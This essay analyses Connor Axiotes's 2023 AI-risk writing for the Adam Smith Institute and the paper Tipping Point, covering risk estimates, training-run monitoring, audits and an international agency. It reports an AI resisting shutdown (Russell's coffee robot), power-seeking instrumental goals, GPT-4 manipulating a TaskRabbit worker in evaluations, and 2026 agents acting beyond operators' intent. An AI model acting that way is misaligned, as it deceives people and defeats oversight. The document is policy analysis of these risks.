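# Connor Axiotes's AI policy commentary at the Adam Smith Institute

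## Axiotes at the Adam Smith Institute and his short statements on AI

Connor Axiotes is a political communications specialist who worked in 2023 for the Adam Smith Institute ("the Institute"), a free-market think tank in London, and wrote about the risks of artificial intelligence. His AI commentary from that period consists of a blog post on existential risk, a press comment on the UK government's plans for regulating AI, posts in his newsletter, and a long paper, *Tipping Point: On The Edge of Superintelligence*, written with Eddie Bolland. In 2020 the Institute had dismissed the fear that AI might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Axiotes took the fear seriously and wanted the government to act on it, while keeping most of the Institute's economic programme.

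He came to the Institute from party politics. His short biography on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists work on a Prime Minister's campaign team and as senior communications officer for a Transport Minister, as well as two posts at the Institute, Director of Communications and Lead on Resilience and Risk. He probably took up the first around the turn of 2023. Emily Fielder was still the Institute's Head of Communications in November 2022, and by the following January Axiotes was commenting in the *Telegraph* as Director. Much of that job had nothing to do with AI. In response to the Chancellor's growth speech that January, for example, he asked for cheaper childcare, more houses, lower taxes and more private investment. He spoke about AI mainly as the Institute's lead on risk.

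### The Institute's earlier line

The Institute describes itself as free market and neoliberal, and as an advocate of classically liberal policies, which favour free markets, individual liberty and limited government. James Lawson, a Fellow of the Institute who had worked for AI and automation companies, applied classical liberalism to AI in a long paper, *These are the droids you're looking for* (2020). He accepted estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of UK work was at high risk of automation, but expected new jobs to appear as old ones went. He wanted the legal default to be "permissionless innovation", under which developers may build and sell a new technology without asking first, and the state steps in later if there is good reason. The opposite default, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show that a product is safe. Lawson proposed a £5 million government office to remove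 barriers to AI, and would have allowed prohibitions, fines and licensing only "in the extreme".

The Institute's press officers went further than he did. In their release, *Embrace AI to kickstart 4th industrial revolution*, they grouped Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings of an existential threat with the fear of mass unemployment. They called these worries "unfounded" on the ground that they rest on the Luddite fallacy, the mistake of supposing that people and machines compete for a fixed number of jobs. That argument may address the fear of unemployment, but it has no bearing on whether a very capable AI system might kill people, so it didn't answer Hawking's warning. Lawson passed quickly over the apocalypse in his introduction and turned to jobs, which he thought were the more realistic worry. He added that his recommendations would hold up even if the doomsayers proved right.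 This is plausible for unemployment, since he also wanted £1 billion of the welfare budget spent on experiments such as retraining vouchers, but hard to believe for extinction, because an office for removing barriers offers no protection against it.

The Institute returned to the subject on 9 June 2022, when Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy who has long advocated permissionless innovation, gave a talk there on the governance of AI. Lawson introduced him. Thierer wrote on the blog Technology Liberation Front that they discussed, among other things, the choice between permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle, the prospect of a new Luddite movement, and what people mean by "existential risk" when they talk about AI. The term was therefore in use at the Institute before Axiotes wrote about it, among people inclined to doubt it.

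### The post on existential risk

Axiotes's blog post, the Adam Smith Institute's *Why Existential Risks are really really bad*, mentions ChatGPT and so dates from after the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released that chatbot. It is short and jokey, opening with toilet paper and *Love Island*, and it is addressed to people who have never met the idea. Axiotes separated global catastrophes, such as world wars, from events that kill or impede so many people, "perhaps 99 per cent or more", that humanity may never recover. He gave four types:

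- climate disaster, in which he included asteroid strikes and nuclear winter as possible causes;
- nuclear war, for instance between the United States and Russia;
- natural and man-made pathogens, the latter within reach of terrorists as genetic technology improves;
- AI that becomes as clever as people or cleverer, and does not act in their interests.

Axiotes wrote only a few lines on AI. He thought ChatGPT would not take over the world, but asked how people could make sure that a much more powerful successor did not turn them into paperclips. This refers to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything, including people.

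Axiotes took his estimate of the danger from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. The post doesn't break that figure down, but Ord (2021) does in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk*, using estimates from his book *The Precipice*. The table below shows the parts that most closely match Axiotes's four types, along with the equivalent yearly and daily odds if the risk is constant.

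| Cause | Ord's chance over 100 years | Per year, at a constant rate | Per day, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 37 million |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 37 million |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 200,000 |

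AI accounts for more than half of Ord's 1 in 6 total. Climate change and nuclear war, which come first in the post, add little to it. A reader who accepts the total on Ord's authority is therefore mostly accepting a claim about AI, the risk on which Axiotes gave the least detail. Ord called the numbers "rough estimates", and they are one philosopher's considered judgement, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

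Axiotes then asked his readers whether they would drive today if the journey had a 1-in-6 chance of killing them. The comparison is bad because Ord's 1 in 6 covers every cause over a hundred years, while the driver faces the same odds in a single journey. At a constant rate, Ord's estimate comes to about 1 in 200,000 a day, some 33,000 times less than the driver's risk. The rate may not be constant, because the danger from an AI system that does not exist yet may arrive all at once when somebody builds it. But even if the whole of Ord's 1 in 10 for AI fell within a single decade, the daily risk in that decade would average about 1 in 35,000, still thousands of times smaller than the driver's.

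Humanity also cannot opt out of the century the way a driver can stay at home, so asking "would you drive?" is pointless for asteroids and volcanoes. The question is more useful for AI, because companies and governments decide whether to build it.

Even after the correction, a person who lives for eighty years has about a 1-in-7 chance of seeing a catastrophe of this kind, on the same constant-rate assumption, and most people would want their government to do something about odds like that. The corrected figures also support Axiotes's next argument, which the car journey weakens. He gave two reasons why the UK was badly prepared: governments think in the short term, and an existential catastrophe is relatively unlikely. The second seems to conflict with his post's message that such events are likelier than people think. Over a five-year parliament, though, Ord's figure comes to roughly 1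 in 110. A minister who spends money on hospitals instead will very probably reach the next election without a catastrophe, as will the next minister, so together they can neglect a danger that is large over a lifetime.

To emphasize this point, Axiotes quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He took it to mean that no policy can do any good if everyone has died. But Russell coined the line to explain why a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. That is one of the main arguments for expecting trouble from advanced AI, and including it would have made the post stronger.

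The post proposes one concrete measure, a Chief Risk Officer for the government, an idea Axiotes credited to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Ord had described the job in 2021 as part of a "three lines of defence" scheme borrowed from private companies. The officer alone would be accountable for how the government manages extreme risks, and could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to a plan. Ord estimated that the whole scheme would cost £8.26 million a year. If every existential catastrophe killed everyone, and the scheme cut the yearly risk by one part in a thousand, it would save on average about 120 British lives a year, at around £70,000 each. If Ord's odds are ten times too high, the cost rises to £700,000 a life, which is still defensible. But a reduction of one part in a thousand is doubtful, because much of the danger from AI and engineered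 pathogens arises outside Britain, and Axiotes gave no reason to think that an official in Whitehall could reduce it by that much.

He ended by writing that the Institute's work on AI had "rightly" concentrated on jobs, but that "we should probably start thinking a little harder" about existential risks. He did not mention that the Institute had called such fears unfounded.

### The White Paper and the "nuclear blast"

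On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a White Paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". It proposed no new AI regulator and, initially, no new law. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, would each deal with AI in their own field, guided by five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means of contesting decisions. The principles gave regulators no new enforcement powers, though the government expected to later add a legal duty to have regard to them. Central government functions would monitor risks that cut across sectors and help the regulators coordinate. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, thought this approach suited uses of AI within a single sector. They were more worried about general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors, and noted that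 the government had settled little about the resources of the central functions.

Axiotes also had general-purpose systems in mind. The trade magazine GeoConnexion reported that the Institute broadly welcomed the White Paper but urged caution, and quoted Axiotes, its Research Lead on Resilience, Risk, and State Capacity. He said the country should not risk "inventing a nuclear blast" before learning "how to keep it in the shell", and should not treat safety as an afterthought. The metaphor is muddled, since no shell can contain a nuclear explosion. Taken literally, it is a reason not to set one off at all, which is a much stronger position than broadly welcoming a policy without new legal powers. In the quoted remarks, Axiotes also names nothing in the White Paper that he would change. Through him, a think tank known for its dislike of precaution publicly called for some, without specifying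 how much.

Axiotes had used the same image in his newsletter, *Rules of the Game*, the day after the White Paper came out. The newsletter's archive lists a post of 30 March 2023 called "Unaligned AI: a nuclear blast without the shell". Its subtitle presents AI safety work as the only way into a world of abundance and adds that Elon Musk "might be (somewhat) right". Axiotes was presumably referring to a widely reported open letter Musk had just signed, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Less than three years earlier, the Institute had named Musk among the people whose worries it considered unfounded.

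In two further newsletter posts, Axiotes discussed ideas that later went into *Tipping Point*. On 4 May he suggested a basic income as a remedy if superhuman AI priced people out of work, and on 1 June he recommended outside auditors for AI models. He also debated AI policy in CapX's podcast episode *The big AI debate* with Matthew Feeney, Head of Tech at the Centre for Policy Studies, another free-market think tank. The producers introduced the episode as an attempt to get away from the quarrel between "doomers" and utopians.

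Axiotes was less guarded on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is often discussed. In comments there, which he did not present as the Institute's view, he brought up an international system, run by governments, for monitoring AI companies and their computing power. He urged AI companies to get to know legislators before a crisis, and wondered whether OpenAI, arguably the best connected of them, was the right one to shape safety policy. He also thought that anyone who wanted to "scare people" about AI needed more vivid material than the dense technical explanations then available. His blog post, which uses paperclips and a fatal car journey as examples, reads like an attempt to provide it.

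### *Tipping Point*

The Institute published *Tipping Point*, by Axiotes and Bolland, on 27 September 2023, and describes it on its website as a discussion paper. Bolland had been a research assistant at the Institute and was by then a first-year undergraduate at Oxford. He had argued in an opinion article, *AI has officially entered the zeitgeist*, that safety rules in one country would achieve little without a global approach, and that Britain was well placed to lead one.

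The author note in Axiotes and Bolland (2023) lists the Adam Smith Institute as a former employer of Axiotes and gives his job as Strategic Communications lead at Conjecture, which it describes as the largest AI safety company in the UK. His job there matters because the paper recommends public money for AI safety research and compulsory outside audits of the largest models, and a company in that business could gain from both. The note discloses the connection but doesn't show how much of the text Axiotes wrote before he changed jobs.

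On employment, the paper largely follows the Institute's earlier position. Axiotes and Bolland cited Lawson to support the view that automation will create new jobs, and like him they wanted trials of a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low earnings, in case it does not. They differed from him in how they defined artificial general intelligence. Lawson had defined it as a machine that matches or exceeds people in any kind of intelligence. Axiotes and Bolland used a single definition for general intelligence and superintelligence, covering systems that are better than people at every kind of task the two share. Many researchers distinguish the two because there may be a period in which machines equal people without exceeding them, and the length of that period affects how much time a government has to react.

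The paper's definition of alignment also has two parts. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, and a very capable one must also not harm humanity or try to disempower it. These conditions can conflict, as when a system helps a terrorist design a pathogen and so meets the first but not the second. An auditor who checked only whether the system followed its users' instructions would miss the danger. Misuse of this kind is one of the dangers listed in the paper's opening summary.

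## What the 2023 paper proposed for overseeing advanced AI

Besides misuse, Axiotes and Bolland feared that an AI system might do great harm without anyone intending it. They started from the fact that the engineers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not understand their inner workings well. A model learns its behaviour from data rather than written rules, so its makers cannot easily tell what it will do in a new situation. OpenAI had admitted in a May 2023 report on its own models that "we do not understand how they work".

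A future system might also be "agentic", which in the paper means that it has goals of its own and acts on them. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would also have a reason to gather resources. These are instrumental goals, which serve the main one. The paper illustrates them by retelling the paperclip story from Axiotes's blog post, using pins instead of paperclips.

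In this version, the AI turns everything on Earth into pins "not understanding" that it will make the planet uninhabitable. That spoils the example, because a superintelligence, as the paper defines it, would understand the consequences. The usual worry is that it would have no reason to care about them, and more knowledge would not change that.

They added that a system cleverer than people might rewrite its own code and design better hardware, and so become cleverer still. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It was speculation in 2023, and the full version still is. But on 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. There was evidence that this was speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs, including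 its caveat that nobody knows whether AI could do the job with no people involved (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

Finally, few researchers were working on the problem. The paper's introduction compares tens of thousands of people working on AI's capabilities with fewer than 300 working directly on safety. A later chapter compares 100,000 with 300, and also says that 2 per cent of AI research is relevant to safety. Three hundred is 0.3 per cent of 100,000, and the two percentages presumably differ because one counts people and the other counts publications. Axiotes and Bolland admitted that such ratios are crude. The share was small on either count, though a ratio can't show how many researchers would be enough.

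Alongside these warnings, they wrote that the vast majority of AI models, "nearing 99%", are harmless. They gave no source for the number, and it doesn't measure the total danger, since one catastrophic model would outweigh any number of harmless ones. But it does explain why they proposed that the government watch the few most powerful models and leave the rest alone.

### Monitoring training runs

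The main safeguard in *Tipping Point* is a system for monitoring the largest models from before training until after release. Developers would report at four stages. Axiotes and Bolland took this reporting scheme from a proposal that Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone made earlier in 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

| Stage | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Before training | The compute (processing power and memory) it expects to use; the test scores it predicts, judging from smaller models |
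| During training | Any substantial change in the compute; any alarming test result, such as a new dangerous ability |
| Before release | The compute it used in the end; the compute it expects to need for running the model; results of capability tests on the finished model; any plans for further training |
| After release | Substantial changes in the compute needed to run the model; new test results, especially any that reveal a high-risk ability |

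The forecasts make the later reports more useful. If a developer predicts that its model will fail a test of hacking ability, and the half-trained model passes, the overseer learns that the developer underestimated the model, and there is still time to stop training.

Everything in the table comes from the developer, however. Axiotes and Bolland also wrote that the overseer would need much broader access, including to companies' data, algorithms and compute, yet they called the system "unobtrusive". They described it as multilateral but placed it in the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new team inside the British government. A British team alone would see few of the runs that matter, because most of the largest take place in the United States, as they note elsewhere in the paper. Even Google DeepMind, a London company, ran its largest models there.

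In the same passage they quoted, and agreed with, the idea that high-risk training runs should require "advance approval". This amounts to licensing, although their recommendations on training runs do not use the word. They also cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked for a government agency to license large models. Lawson had accepted licensing only in extreme cases.

The phrase comes from Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study of how states check that others keep their promises about nuclear weapons. Baker asked readers to imagine, "optimistically", that a few leading countries agreed on such a rule and that an excellent, independent auditor gave the approval. Axiotes and Bolland dropped the word "optimistically" and replaced the auditor with their monitoring system, which makes the approval closer to a government permit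 than an outside expert's check.

By late 2026, UK law required neither the reports nor the permits that *Tipping Point* proposed. The government had set up the Taskforce before the paper came out. It turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute, but no evidence links the paper to these changes. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for the most capable models. The ten gaps it listed included insufficient controls on training, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. Axiotes and Bolland had asked for a register of incidents in 2023. In October 2026, ministers were still considering how companies might report serious incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's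 *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### Compulsory audits

Axiotes and Bolland wanted developers' reports to be checked, so they proposed mandatory third-party audits for the "largest/riskiest" training runs. In these audits, a body independent of the developer would test a model's abilities and risks. Their example was ARC Evals, a research group that had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 by trying to make it misbehave in a controlled setting. Axiotes and Bolland reported that the testers got the model to write and run code, and to manipulate a person into doing a task on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring odd-job workers. ARC Evals did not think the systems of the day could get very far on their own, but it wanted tests in place before they could.

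The testers had worked with an older version of GPT-4 and without all the data they needed. Axiotes and Bolland concluded that auditors must have "complete and unfettered access" to the model and its training data and should test it before and after release, and that the public should learn of any harms or failures. They quoted Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, who wanted companies to pass a safety evaluation before making a model more capable, as well as before releasing it, because using it inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

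The rule needs more detail than the paper gave it. An official can work out the size of a training run in advance from the chips and time the developer plans to use, but much of the risk becomes clear only through the testing that the rule is meant to trigger. The paper set no threshold for size or risk, and did not say what should happen to a model that failed. It cited a fake video of President Zelenskyy surrendering and a fake picture of smoke near the Pentagon that briefly sent share prices down, but people can make such things with modest tools that an audit of the largest models would never cover. It also cited a survey in which 98 per cent of experts agreed that leading AI companies should carry out risk assessments, outside audits and similar checks, but that agreement is not evidence that the law should force companies to do so.

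Full access carries risks. A trained model is among its developer's most valuable secrets, and each outside body with access to it gives thieves another way to steal it. The tests may also go wrong. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents under test or in development took real-world actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. The institute, which had deliberately given its agents internet access, stopped the work, published an investigation and began to tighten its controls. A law that multiplied the number of auditors would have to set security standards for them, and *Tipping Point* includes none.

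No British law requires an audit of this kind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explained in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. A statute would help, because Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country. But it could not force an American company to defy Washington, and the company might release the model elsewhere first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included the lack of statutory powers for model access among the ten gaps it identified. Twelve days after the committee's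 report came out, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### An international agency on the nuclear model

Since so much of the industry lies outside Britain, Axiotes and Bolland wanted monitoring and audits to come under an International Agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Britain would take the lead in creating it and would approach "strategic foes" as well as allies. The agency would:

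- run the monitoring system and the audits, with power to enforce them in countries that had signed up;
- give countries and companies technical advice on safe deployment;
- set safety standards that do not hinder innovation;
- conduct and support research on safety and alignment;
- prepare for emergencies in which AI causes serious harm, and tell members what to do.

Most of this needs only money and staff. Enforcement is much harder, because states would have to let foreign inspectors into the data centres of their most valuable companies. To show that this could work, Axiotes and Bolland quoted Baker's conclusion that the problems would "mostly be challenges that were successfully addressed in nuclear arms control". In that passage they left out that Baker's conclusion depends on "certain preparations" and covers only AI development that uses very large amounts of compute, checked through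 mechanisms built into the chips. They quoted the preparations a few pages later. Baker called these "tall orders", as engineers would have to find affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a first, incomplete system that they could strengthen when the political will arose.

In nuclear inspection, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors measure, count and film to check that none is missing. As far as the public knows, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the early system concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb through a secret programme in buildings next to those inspectors visited. After the programme was discovered in 1991, states widened the IAEA's powers to look for undeclared facilities. The paper's reporting scheme for AI has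 the same gap, because if a developer reported only four of its five training runs, nothing in the scheme would reveal the fifth.

The largest AI training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain, so an inspectorate could track chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. Chips might also keep a log of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving traces, and inspectors could check developers' declarations against it.

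The comparison is weaker beyond the hardware. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for weapons scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker found no obvious equivalent in AI. Nuclear inspectors have also not had to judge software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the difference to measurement, since experts can check a physical quantity against an objective standard but have no comparable method for detecting in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

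An inspector can find out by counting chips that a model is large, but not whether it is aligned, which the monitoring system was also supposed to track. The paper starts from the premise that developers do not understand how their models work inside, and if they don't, an auditor with complete access won't either. The auditor can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so, but if a model passes, it may be safe or the auditor may have failed to ask the right question. Audits are therefore better suited to enforcing a rule that developers must stop when a particular ability appears than to certifying alignment. One of Baker's examples is such a rule, under which training stops once a model's hacking ability reaches a set level on an objective test.

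Axiotes and Bolland also worried that AI might not allow a delay like the one they described at the IAEA, which they wrote took eight years from its establishment in 1953 to pass its first legislation. They urged the government to make this point at the AI Safety Summit it was about to hold at Bletchley Park. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, but it was established in 1957, the date they gave two pages earlier.

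Three years later, no such agency existed. National bodies do some of the milder work the paper listed. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up organisations like the AI Security Institute, and several use its testing software. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).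 Burnham hopes that the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, will agree a "Manchester Compact". One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks. This is similar to the purpose of the audits the paper proposed, but the Prime Minister's Office did not propose an inspectorate.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Axiotes and Bolland also wanted Britain to initiate a statement by the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The five would promise to "air-gap" their nuclear weapons facilities from AI. By this they meant keeping AI out of weapons and early-warning systems altogether, though an air gap is strictly the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. They feared that an AI might hack into such a system, or that an AI a state had installed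 in its own system might raise a false alarm and provoke a real attack.

The paper's example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more and dismissed the alert. Investigators later traced it to sunlight on high clouds. The incident is good evidence for keeping a person in place who can question the system's warnings, but weaker evidence for removing the system, because Petrov's judgment was enough in that case.

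Several governments have accepted the more modest rule. Axiotes and Bolland quoted an American declaration of February 2023 on "human control and involvement" in decisions about nuclear weapons, and wrote that the UK should follow suit, though Britain had already made that commitment with France and the United States in a joint working paper for the treaty's 2022 review conference. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

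These commitments allow AI in early warning as long as a person makes the decision, and none of them binds Russia. The fuller promise in *Tipping Point* would be hard to verify because a satellite can photograph missile silos but not the software in a command bunker.

### Access to models and biosecurity

Even a well-audited model can help someone who means harm, so Axiotes and Bolland wanted to control access through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let outsiders send requests to a model while it stays on its owner's computers. They favoured giving small firms and researchers more of this access through a public computing platform, provided that applicants stated what they meant to do and the host knew who was using which model. The government would simply monitor most users, but riskier uses would face tighter rules, such as limits on altering the model, and would be refused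 if no clear benefit justified the risk.

The 2023 paper's reasons for its proposals included research in which a chatbot suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to produce them and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The paper also described ChaosGPT, a program instructed to be destructive, which identified nuclear fallout as the best way to destroy humanity.

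The paper proposed giving API access only to verified researchers or firms, through the public platform, but it is unclear whether this rule covers all commercial access or only the platform. If it covers all commercial access, Duolingo, the language-learning company the paper used as an example of a harmless customer, would need official approval to build an ordinary product. If it covers only the platform, a terrorist could buy access elsewhere. The tiers also would not restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers were producing more and more of these models, and that they are difficult to control after release.

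Under the paper's biosecurity proposals, researchers would need a licence to manipulate high-risk pathogens and could lose it if inspectors found violations. Laboratories would report incidents and worrying results to the Cabinet Office. A national network would sequence pathogens from people and the environment, and flag any that looked unusual or modified. These measures do not depend on controlling the AI model, and they work whether or not an attacker had help from AI. Britain can adopt them on its own.

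Axiotes and Bolland were less consistent on scientific openness. Discussing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, they named open access as one way to limit harmful uses, but in the next paragraph they called the release of its code dangerous. They ended by asking for restrictions on sharing sensitive methods and data.

The 2023 paper proposed managing these risks inside government through all of Ord's Three Lines of Defence, whereas Axiotes's blog post had asked only for the Chief Risk Officer. The other two lines are eight units in government departments, to handle risk day to day, and an independent National Extreme Risk Institute, to audit and advise. The paper called Ord's £8.26 million "a pittance", but that figure covers only the three lines. It gives no cost for the pathogen network, which would need laboratories and staff all year round and could easily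 cost more.

In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. That brings AI risk before the most senior minister, but the committee must also promote AI's opportunities, whereas Ord's officer would be responsible only for extreme risks.

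## How the paper squared oversight with free-market principles

For years the Institute had asked ministers to clear obstacles from the path of new technology. In *Tipping Point*, Axiotes and Bolland asked them to monitor it, audit it and in some cases license it. They never set out in one place why the two requests are compatible, but the reasons they gave in different chapters fit together as an argument:

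1. New technology is welcome by default, because it generally creates "huge wealth and empowerment".
2. Superintelligence differs from the printing press or the combustion engine, because it might have goals of its own and act on them.
3. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods.
4. The state should therefore act on the few systems that carry the risk and leave the rest alone.

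For the third step, they quoted Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord's contribution to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's 2014 report. A public good, such as local street lighting, benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so people wait for others to pay. AI safety has the same property because a company that makes its model safer bears the whole cost, while most of the people it protects will never be its customers. Most free-market economists accept public goods as a reason for the state to act, so the argument suited the Institute's readers.

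The same reasoning applies to governments. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so nearly everyone who would benefit from its spending on AI safety lives elsewhere. Beckstead and Ord warned that even a large country may spend too little, and that a single country outside an agreement could cause severe problems. The argument therefore supports an international agency more strongly than it supports Britain acting alone.

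The public-goods argument justifies paying for something, such as safety research. Compulsory audits need a different justification, such as the risk a company imposes on people who have not agreed to it, which economists call an externality. Axiotes and Bolland also used that word in their chapter on regulation, but did not separate the two ideas. The externality argument would have supported their case better because it does not need the second step, since people can misuse a model that has no goals of its own.

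Axiotes and Bolland also missed an argument against Lawson's "permissionless innovation", which relies on correcting mistakes after they happen. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to correct them. The pair came close to this point when they warned against making policy "reactively rather than proactively".

### How wide the exception is

Axiotes and Bolland wanted the exception to be narrow. They praised the White Paper's approach as "sensible techno-optimist and regulatory-realist" and objected that the European Union's proposed AI Act went too far. The Act would supposedly cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent, and a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system might pay up to €400,000 to comply.

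These figures came from a July 2021 report by the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, so they cover only the first draft of the Act, which regulated AI mainly by its uses. Hadfield (2026) recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the EU added requirements for generative AI in the last stages, after the release of ChatGPT. The estimate therefore leaves out the part of the Act closest to what Axiotes and Bolland wanted. A cost estimate also cannot show that a law goes too far, because that depends on how much harm the law prevents. Axiotes and Bolland gave no estimate of what their own audits would cost.

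The objection to the EU's rules is still consistent with the paper's plan. Those rules would have applied to a small firm that sold software for sorting job applications, whereas the plan would apply to the companies that train the largest models.

This difference in scope also largely reconciles a permissive regime with advance approval for high-risk training runs, since most developers would build without asking and a few would need permission first. But developers have to know which runs need permission, and the paper sets no threshold for this, just as it sets none for the audits. A high threshold might affect four or five companies, but a low one might require any well-funded start-up to get a permit before it could begin work. Britain would then have adopted the precautionary principle that the Institute had long opposed.

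### Regulatory markets

Axiotes and Bolland wanted private regulators to write and enforce the detailed rules. Clark and Hadfield had proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) because they thought governments lacked the money and technical staff to keep up. In 2017, Google's parent company alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development, compared with a total of about $6 billion for the US National Science Foundation. Clark worked at OpenAI, which such a scheme would regulate.

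Their scheme would work like this for driverless cars:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every carmaker has to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.
4. The regulator writes and enforces its own rules. It might collect data from the cars, use machine learning to find dangerous behaviour, and fine carmakers that do not correct it.
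5. The government checks the accident rate among each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Regulators would compete on price and efficiency, but all would have to meet the same safety standard. Officials might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

Axiotes and Bolland shortened this to four tasks for the government: define the outcomes, create the market, accredit the most effective regulators through a competition, and oversee them. They left out the requirement that companies buy supervision, without which a company could decline it. They also didn't mention switching regulators or revoking licences. Their summary of the proposal is vaguer still, with private experts "helping with" AI legislation, which sounds more like consultancy than regulation.

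The main objection is that a private regulator is paid by the companies it regulates, and may win their business by being lenient. Credit rating agencies are the best-known example. Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that they later abruptly downgraded to junk. Clark and Hadfield replied that the agencies had failed for lack of supervision. The American financial regulator approved them in 1973 without overseeing their work, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating how they produced their ratings. In a regulatory market, the government would license the regulators and test their results.

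Clark and Hadfield found a more hopeful precedent in medical devices, where private auditors inspect manufacturers on behalf of five countries, whose officials audit the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 to 2,711 between January 2017 and August 2018, though they thought it too early to judge the effect on safety. Their British example is less encouraging. Nine approved bodies regulate lawyers in England and Wales under a public board, but they compete little because each profession has its own training and a lawyer cannot easily move to another.

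The reply to the objection is convincing for driverless cars, because accidents are common enough to count. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because a government cannot judge regulators by counting existential catastrophes. The government would have to rely on safety tests, and to know whether those tests were any good, it would need the expertise it was hoping to buy.

The small number of companies is another difficulty. Clark and Hadfield warned that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a given type of AI. If six companies trained the largest models and three regulators had two clients each, losing one client would halve a regulator's business, so each regulator would have a strong reason to keep both clients happy. Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to ordinary AI products, which Axiotes and Bolland mostly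 wanted to leave alone, than to the few models that worried them.

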